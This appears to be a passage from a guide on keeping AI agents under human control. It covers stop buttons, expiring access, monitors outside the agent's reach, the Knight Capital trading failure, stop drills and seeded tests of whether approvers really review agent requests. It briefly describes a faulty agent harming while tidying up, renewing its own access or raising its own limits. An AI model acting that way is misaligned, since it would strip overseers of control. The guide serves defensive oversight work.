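Sometimes the agent needs a few seconds to tidy up, as in a category 1 stop. Because a faulty agent could go on tidying up forever, the software should set a time limit, such as ten seconds, and then cut the agent off even if it hasn't finished. In the example above, the agent would delete 20 more emails in those ten seconds. A faulty agent may do further harm while it is meant to be tidying up, which is a reason to let the surrounding software do the tidying instead.

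Whether an agent should tidy up before it stops depends on what it is doing. An agent sending customer data to a stranger should lose its connection immediately, even if that leaves a file half-written. The company should decide this beforehand for each kind of job, so that the person who stops the agent needs only one button.

### The dead-man's switch

A dead-man's switch stops a machine when its operator stops responding. For example, a train driver may have to keep pressing a pedal or handle, and the train brakes if the driver collapses and lets go. This differs from a veto, where an action goes ahead unless someone objects.

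The simplest automatic stop is access that expires. An agent could have permission to work for 30 minutes at a time, for example, and its owner would have to renew it. The agent then stops even if nobody notices a problem, decides to act or reaches the control. But an agent that performs two actions a second can still complete 3,600 in 30 minutes. Renewing its access every five minutes would cut that to 600, but the owner would have to answer 12 prompts an hour instead of two and would be more likely to approve them out of habit.

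The owner can't renew an agent's access while asleep, so the company needs two ways to renew it. During the day, a person can renew the access of an agent doing risky work. At night, a separate monitoring program could renew it if the agent's spending, error rate and number of actions are within their limits. If the monitor crashes, nothing renews the access and the agent stops. The monitor must run outside the agent's control, or a faulty agent could keep renewing its own access.

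The owner's silence can still trigger a stop if it lasts long enough. If she hasn't checked in by 9 a.m., the agent finishes its current step and stops. She may have overslept, but she may also be ill, and an agent with access to the company's bank account shouldn't work for days without anyone knowing what it is doing.

### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Knight Capital, a US stockbroker, lost more than $460 million on the morning of 1 August 2012, in what may be the most expensive failure to stop automated software. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order by the US stock market regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), describes what happened. Knight settled without admitting or denying the findings.

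Knight's order router, the program that sent customers' orders to the exchanges, ran on eight servers. In the days before, a technician had installed new code on only seven of them. The eighth still had an old function that Knight had stopped using in 2003. The function had originally counted the shares it bought or sold and stopped when an order was complete, but Knight moved the counter in 2005 and never retested the rest of the function. The new code reused a setting that had once switched the old function on. When the market opened, orders with that setting activated the old function on the eighth server, which kept trading because it could no longer detect when an order was complete.

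The router turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades in about 45 minutes, or roughly 1,500 a second. The eventual loss averaged about $10 million for each of those minutes.

Knight could have noticed the fault sooner, because its systems sent staff 97 emails that referred to it, starting at 8:01 a.m., almost an hour and a half before the market opened. Knight hadn't designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them. After the opening, senior staff saw a large position building up in one account. The monitoring screen didn't show the account's limit or sound an alarm, and it lagged when trading was heavy.

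Knight took even longer to decide what to do. It had no procedure for halting the router and no clear guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system from the market. Its technicians looked for the cause while the router kept trading. In one attempted repair, before they knew what was wrong, they removed the new code from the seven servers that were working properly. This exposed the old function on those servers too, and new orders began to trigger it there.

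The account also had a limit of $2 million, but Knight hadn't connected it to anything that could block an order. By the end, Knight held unwanted positions worth about $6.65 billion. If they had grown at a steady rate, they would have passed $2 million in less than a second, too fast for any person to react. Certain strategies in one of Knight's trading groups did shut down automatically when they exceeded their limits, so the firm knew how to build such a cut-off.

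US trading rules already required such limits. Rule 15c3-5, which the SEC adopted in 2010, requires brokers with direct market access to have controls that block certain orders before they reach the market. These are orders that exceed pre-set credit or capital limits, or that appear to be mistakes because of their price or size or because they are duplicates. Knight paid $12 million to settle the first case the SEC brought under this rule (SEC, 2013).

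The European Union also explicitly requires a kill function, in Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589. An investment firm that trades by algorithm must be able to cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders immediately, and to tell which algorithm and which trader, desk or client is responsible for each order. Knight's staff struggled to trace orders this way on the day, because the account where the positions appeared held several kinds of trade.

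A kill function cancels only the orders that haven't gone through. Knight would still have owned every share it had bought before using one, just as the coffee-parts owner can't recall an email that a customer has opened. For an agent, the equivalent of a pre-trade limit is a check in the program that makes payments or sends email. A spending limit that only appears on the owner's dashboard would fail as Knight's did.

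### A stop control for a tired person

The person who has to stop an agent may be half awake, out of the office and unsure what is wrong. The design below is a proposal reasoned from the factory rules and from what went wrong for Yue and Knight. Nobody seems to have tested which stop controls tired people use well.

The stop control should be one large button, in the same place in every app the company uses for its agents. One press should end the agent's runs and sub-agents, suspend its scheduled jobs, revoke its credentials and cancel unsent messages, so that the person pressing it doesn't have to choose between different kinds of stop. The screen should then list anything still running, such as a batch of emails at an outside service, with a phone number or link for stopping it.

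Anyone on duty should be able to press the stop button from any device. If the owner is on a plane and a customer phones about a 90% discount, the employee who takes the call should be able to stop the agent's emails. OpenClaw silently ignores a stop command from anyone who isn't on its list of authorised users, so a company that uses it needs to add everyone who might be on duty. The button also needs to work without relying on the agent's own computer, in case that computer is overloaded or offline.

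A company should not penalize an employee for a stop that turns out to be unnecessary. An employee who expects to justify every stop will look for proof before acting, and Knight lost an average of about $170,000 a second while its technicians looked for the cause. The company can still ask what happened, since an unnecessary stop often reveals a confusing alert or a badly described task.

One person should be enough to stop the agent, but restarting it should require two. The first person explains what went wrong and what has changed, and the second checks the explanation independently, starting with the list of leftover jobs. In a company of twelve people, the second person may be asleep, so the agent stays off until morning. For most of the agent's work, this is no worse than holding a request overnight. If the shop depends on the agent for something urgent, such as restarting a crashed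 checkout, the company needs a way to do that task by hand.

Automatic limits can stop the agent when nobody is available to press a button. The owner could set each limit a little above the agent's total on its busiest normal night. If the agent has never sent more than 40 emails or spent more than €3,000 in one night, its limits might be 60 emails and €4,000. The apology to 300 customers would exceed the email limit, so her approval of that email should raise the limit for that batch only. The agent must not be able to raise its own limits.

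The company should then rehearse a stop with a harmless test agent that writes a numbered line to a file every second. The agent also starts a sub-agent, a background command and a job scheduled for ten minutes later, each of which writes to its own file. Someone on duty tries to stop all of them from a phone. The lines written after the button press show how long the stop took, and any file that is still growing belongs to a process the stop missed. Ten minutes later, the scheduled job's file shows whether it ran anyway.

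Stop drills should use the same mix of tools as the real agent, since a control that stops a simple test may not stop what the agent is running through an email service or on a second computer. The company should repeat the drills whenever it changes its agent software, because an update can change what the control stops. It should also have different people run them, including those who seldom work with the agent. No research seems to establish how often drills are needed, but holding them once a quarter would at least give a deputy some practice before covering for the owner's holiday.

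A drill or a real stop can reveal problems beyond the one that caused it. In October 2011, ten months before its collapse, Knight lost nearly $7.5 million when a trading desk mistakenly used test data to generate live prices. Knight changed that system and added an item to a checklist, but didn't consider whether its other systems could also send mistaken orders.

### Needless stops

If stopping is easy and carries no penalty, people will sometimes stop an agent that was doing nothing wrong. Whether that matters depends on the cost of each mistake. With a chance *p* that the agent is doing harm, a stop is worthwhile when

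*p* × *H* > (1 − *p*) × *C*,

where *H* is the further loss that stopping would prevent and *C* is the cost of a needless stop. If a needless stop costs €30 in lost work and restarting, and a justified one prevents a loss of €3,000, the owner should stop the agent whenever the chance of harm is above about 1%. She would be right to do so even if 98 out of 100 such stops turned out to be needless.

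The objection is stronger when stopping is expensive. Knight's router normally handled at least 1% of all trading in US-listed shares, so disconnecting it by mistake would have disrupted many customers' business. That risk may make a company hesitate. But if stopping the router could prevent $400 million in losses, a 1% chance that it was malfunctioning would have justified the stop, even if a needless one cost $4 million.

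If a faulty alert stops the agent three times a week, the two people who restart it will soon approve the restart without reading the explanation, and somebody may switch off the alert. It is better to fix the alert, and to make stops less disruptive by having the agent save its work often enough that it can resume where it left off. Making the stop button harder to press would leave the alert faulty and delay justified stops.

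The stop button should require a login that staff already have open on their phones, because an outsider who could halt the agent at will could keep invoices from being paid and customers from getting replies. The owner can let employees use the button freely. If one of them stops the agent at midnight over an odd email that turns out to be harmless, a few customers wait until morning for a reply.

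## Testing whether approvers still review

A company can test whether its stop button works by running a drill, which takes about ten minutes. Finding out whether approvers still review what they approve takes far longer, because someone who read every line and someone who approved without reading can leave identical entries in the approval log.

### What the log can show

Approval times and clicks on evidence can give a false picture of how carefully someone reviewed a request. For example, a warehouse manager might approve an order for 200 rubber seals after four seconds because he counted the shelf that morning, knows the price and only has to check the quantity. A bookkeeper might open a payment to a new account, click on the invoice, take a phone call and approve the payment eleven minutes later without having read anything. She would look more careful in the log because she took longer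 and opened the invoice.

| Sign in the log | What it can reveal | What it can't reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Time per decision | An approval too fast for anyone to have read the request | Whether a slower approver was reading |
| Refusal rate | A sudden change that is worth asking about | Whether the refused requests were the harmful ones |
| Edits | That the approver read the part she changed | Whether she read the rest |
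| Opened evidence | That an approver never looked at it | Whether she understood it when she did |

The coffee-parts owner might have corrected the greeting in the apology email before approving it and still missed that the discount code took off 90%. Signs of review, such as edits and time spent, also lose their value once people are rewarded for them. If a company praises reviews of at least 30 seconds, some approvers will wait 30 seconds and then tap yes.

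Hsu and colleagues use the same signs to judge how autonomous a bank's agent is. In their September 2026 draft, a person approves every material action of an agent at tier T2. At T3, the agent handles the whole task and asks for help when it is uncertain or meets a defined hazard. To claim T2, a bank must have logs showing that reviewers take time over their decisions, sometimes edit proposals and sometimes reject them. If reviewers consistently accept by reflex, the agent counts as T3, even if its software requires approval.

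This rule makes careless approval part of the agent's risk rating, so the bank can't treat it as one employee's bad habit. But T3 may be too favorable a rating. A proper T3 agent has triggers that make it ask for help, while an agent built for T2 may have none, because its designers expected a person to check everything. The log alone could also make the warehouse manager look careless, when he was quick because he knew the answer. Hsu and colleagues therefore also suggest mixing incorrect but harmless proposals with the real ones and measuring how many the reviewers catch. This test measures detection directly, so it should count for more than the log when the two disagree.

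### How to run a seeded test

A seeded test is a harmless fake of a dangerous request, placed among real ones. Anthropic's swapped-prompt experiment worked this way, with one fake per person. In a company that pays suppliers, a test could go like this:

1. Someone designs the fake by taking a real past request and changing one fact, such as the account number. The evidence that exposes the change has to be within the approver's reach. A few careful colleagues try the fake first, and if they can't catch it either, it isn't a fair test.
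2. The payment program keeps a private list of fakes and never executes them, whatever the approver answers. Neither the approver nor the agent can see the list.
3. Software chooses a random moment to send the fake, so that nobody learns to expect tests on Monday mornings.
4. The software records whether the approver permits, refuses or postpones the request, how long she takes and which evidence she opens.
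5. It tells her the result at once: "This was a test. The account number differed from the one on file."

If a fake calls for a phone check, the software should count it as caught and reveal the test when the approver opens the supplier's phone number. Otherwise a real supplier will get a worrying call about a payment that doesn't exist.

### Fake weapons in real luggage

Airports have tested baggage screeners this way for at least 20 years. Threat image projection inserts a stored X-ray picture of a gun, knife or bomb into the image of a passenger's real bag. A screener who reports it learns immediately that it was fake. According to the US Transportation Security Administration's page *Threat Image Projection*, the system is meant to keep officers attentive and to evaluate them so the agency can shape their training.

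Screeners at one European airport found 88% of the fake threat images (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022, *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*), even though screeners typically decide within seconds (*Detection measures for visual inspection of X-ray images of passenger baggage*). EU rules require screeners at many airports to retrain and pass an image test before returning to work if their score falls below a minimum.

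It is less certain that the fakes make screeners better at finding real threats. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) cites field research in which airports that had adopted the system detected more threats than airports that hadn't. The airports may have differed in other ways, and outsiders can't easily check because performance data on the system are secret.

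Becker and colleagues' own laboratory experiments show more clearly that fakes can help. In one, 32 students searched for a T or an O among similar letters, and each target appeared in a tenth of the ordinary displays. When the researchers mixed in extra displays that always contained a target and told the students the answer afterwards, the detection rate on the ordinary displays rose from 68% to about 76%. False alarms didn't increase, but they were rare throughout because the letters were easy to tell apart.

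In another of the experiments, though, people got no better at finding a letter that never appeared in the extra displays. Approvers who only see fake requests with a changed account number may get no better at spotting a forbidden attachment. The extra displays also made up a quarter of everything the students saw. An approver with 20 real requests a day would need six or seven fakes a day to match that. A company that sends one a day can measure how well its approvers review, but may not improve their reviewing much.

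Inserting fake test cases may also be no better than adding a second reviewer. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* reports that, in a breast-screening task, inserting them did not raise detection above the level achieved by having two people read each image.

### Practice with frequent threats

Concentrating the fakes in a short session would interrupt real work less. Earlier laboratory studies found that bursts of frequent targets with feedback raised detection, and Wolfe, Brunelli and colleagues (2013) tested this with airport screeners in *Prevalence effects in newly trained airport checkpoint screeners*. According to Scientific American's *Baggage Screeners Detect Danger Better with More Danger to Detect*, the screeners judged five sets of bags, with weapons common in the fourth set and rare in the others. They detected weapons better in the fourth set, and the improvement carried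 over to the fifth. Practice could explain some of that carryover, since the fifth set came last. In the laboratory, Becker and colleagues found that a burst in the middle of the task worked about as well as the same number of extra displays spread throughout it.

Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, attribute such results to what people come to expect. If searchers get feedback only while targets are common, they overestimate how common targets are and keep reporting them more readily afterwards. Feedback on every item can have the opposite effect when targets are rare, because nearly all of it confirms that nothing was there. So a company should tell approvers how they did on the fakes, but shouldn't congratulate them each time they approve something harmless.

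In a practice session, an approver might review ten agent requests, five of them dangerous fakes, and see the right answer after each. Nobody seems to have tried this with approvers, and we don't know how long the benefit would last. The company should exclude practice scores from its measurements, because people look harder when they know half the requests are fake.

### How many tests are enough

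To estimate a detection rate *d* to within a margin *m*, with 95% confidence, a company needs about

*n* = 1.96² × *d*(1 − *d*) / *m*²

tests. For a rate near 80% and a margin of ten percentage points, that is 3.84 × 0.16 / 0.01, or about 62. Halving the margin to five points takes 246 tests. An approver who sees 20 real requests a day would get through the 62 at these speeds:

| Tests | Share of all the requests she sees | Time to reach 62 |
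|---|---|---|
| One a week | 1% | 62 weeks |
| One a day | 5% | About three months |
| Three a day | 13% | About a month |

Real requests can't replace the fake ones. If 2 in 1,000 real requests are harmful, the approver would need more than six years to see 62 harmful ones, and the company would learn which ones she missed only when someone discovered the damage.

Pooling results across a team is faster. Ten approvers who each get one test a week complete 62 tests in just over six weeks. Hofer and Schwaninger (2005), in *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance*, likewise advise airports to aggregate results until the sample is large enough, and to draw the fakes from a large and representative collection. Variety matters because 62 answers to the same fake would be weak evidence of how well approvers catch other dangers.

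A pooled rate measures the approval gate as a whole and can hide big differences between approvers. If three approvers each catch 95% of the fakes and a fourth catches 35%, the team still averages a respectable 80%.

Even a few tests can reveal a serious problem. An approver who detects 80% of fakes would catch one or none out of five less than 1% of the time, so a result that bad deserves immediate attention. But she would miss two or more about a quarter of the time, so two misses are no evidence against her.

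The coffee-parts owner gets only two requests a morning, too few for these statistics. If her office manager plants one fake request a month, her measured rate could still be off by more than 20 points after a year. The fakes would still give her useful practice.

### Objections to testing people this way

Tests add requests for approvers who may already have too many. At two minutes each, 62 tests take about two hours of an approver's time, spread over months if she gets one a day. That is little time to spend finding out whether the approval step works, but a company can also offset the added work by letting a class of harmless requests run without approval.

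Approvers may learn to recognise the fake requests, as airport screeners sometimes do with fake threat images. Riz à Porta and colleagues had 51 screeners rate 600 of the airport's test images, and the screeners judged 34% of them unrealistic. In some images, the weapon seemed to pass through another object. In others, it was somewhere no terrorist would put it, as when a gun lay on top of a small purse. The screeners judged 65% of the images unrealistic when the weapon lay among loose items in a tray, but only 8% when it was in a bag.

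Riz à Porta and colleagues conclude that screeners' scores on fake X-rays probably overstate how well they detect real threats, but can still be used to compare screeners, because those who do better on the fakes also do better on a certification test. A fake agent request is easier to make convincing than a fake X-ray, since it can be a real request with one number changed. If a fake looks exactly like a real fraud, an approver who looks for fakes will find the frauds too. The company should retire each fake after use and ask approvers after each test whether they had guessed that the request was fake.

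Punishing approvers for missed fakes is a more serious danger. An approver who loses pay for every miss, but nothing for refusing harmless requests, can protect herself by refusing everything, which would stop the company's work. The company therefore has to report her false refusal rate alongside her detection rate. Nearly all of her 20 daily requests are harmless, so there is plenty of data, but someone else has to check the ones she refuses. The company also shouldn't discipline anyone over a handful of misses, because a good approver will often miss two out of five fakes.

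Secret tests can also make people feel that their employer is trying to trap them. *Scare tactics* (2009), a paper on raising security awareness, distinguishes penetration testing from scare tactics. In penetration testing, a company has its own defences attacked to find out whether they work. Scare tactics are meant to teach people a lesson when the company already knows that its defences don't work, and the paper considers them less ethical because they may cause anxiety and mistrust. Seeded tests can avoid becoming scare tactics if the company announces them, explains what it records and who will see it, and keeps only the timing and content secret. An announcement may make people more careful, which does no harm as long as the tests continue. It won't necessarily distort the results, since Anthropic's testers knew they were under evaluation and still missed most of the dangerous commands.

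### What to change when detection is low

The pattern of misses often suggests what is wrong.

| Pattern | Likely cause | What to change |
|---|---|---|
| Nearly everyone misses the same fake | The request hides the revealing fact, or nobody knows what it means | The request, or the training |
| People miss more fakes late in a session | Too many requests, or too few breaks | The number of requests and the working hours |
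| One person misses far more than the others | Lack of knowledge, time or interest | That person's training or duties |
| Everyone misses most fakes of every kind | The gate isn't working | What the agent may do without a better check |

Records of which evidence approvers opened help separate these causes. If most approvers who missed a changed account number never opened the payment history, the software could show last month's account number on the main screen. If they opened the history and approved anyway, they may not know how invoice fraud works.

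Mitchell and colleagues recommend that organisations train overseers to recognise their own fatigue, rotate them to protect their attention, and have them keep up their skills for judging the work. Hsu and colleagues suggest forcing reviewers to engage when a request involves a specific hazard. Both are reasonable to try, but neither paper measures how much these steps raise detection rates for agents' requests, so the company has to test again after each change. To show reliably that detection has risen from 60% to 80%, it needs about 80 tests before the change and 80 after.

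In the meantime, the company should limit the damage a careless approval can do. It can lower the agent's payment limit, add an automated reviewer, or require a phone call for every new account. If detection stays low after several changes, the company should stop counting the approver as a safeguard. It should then restrict the agent to actions the company would let run unreviewed, and state in its policy that nobody checks them.
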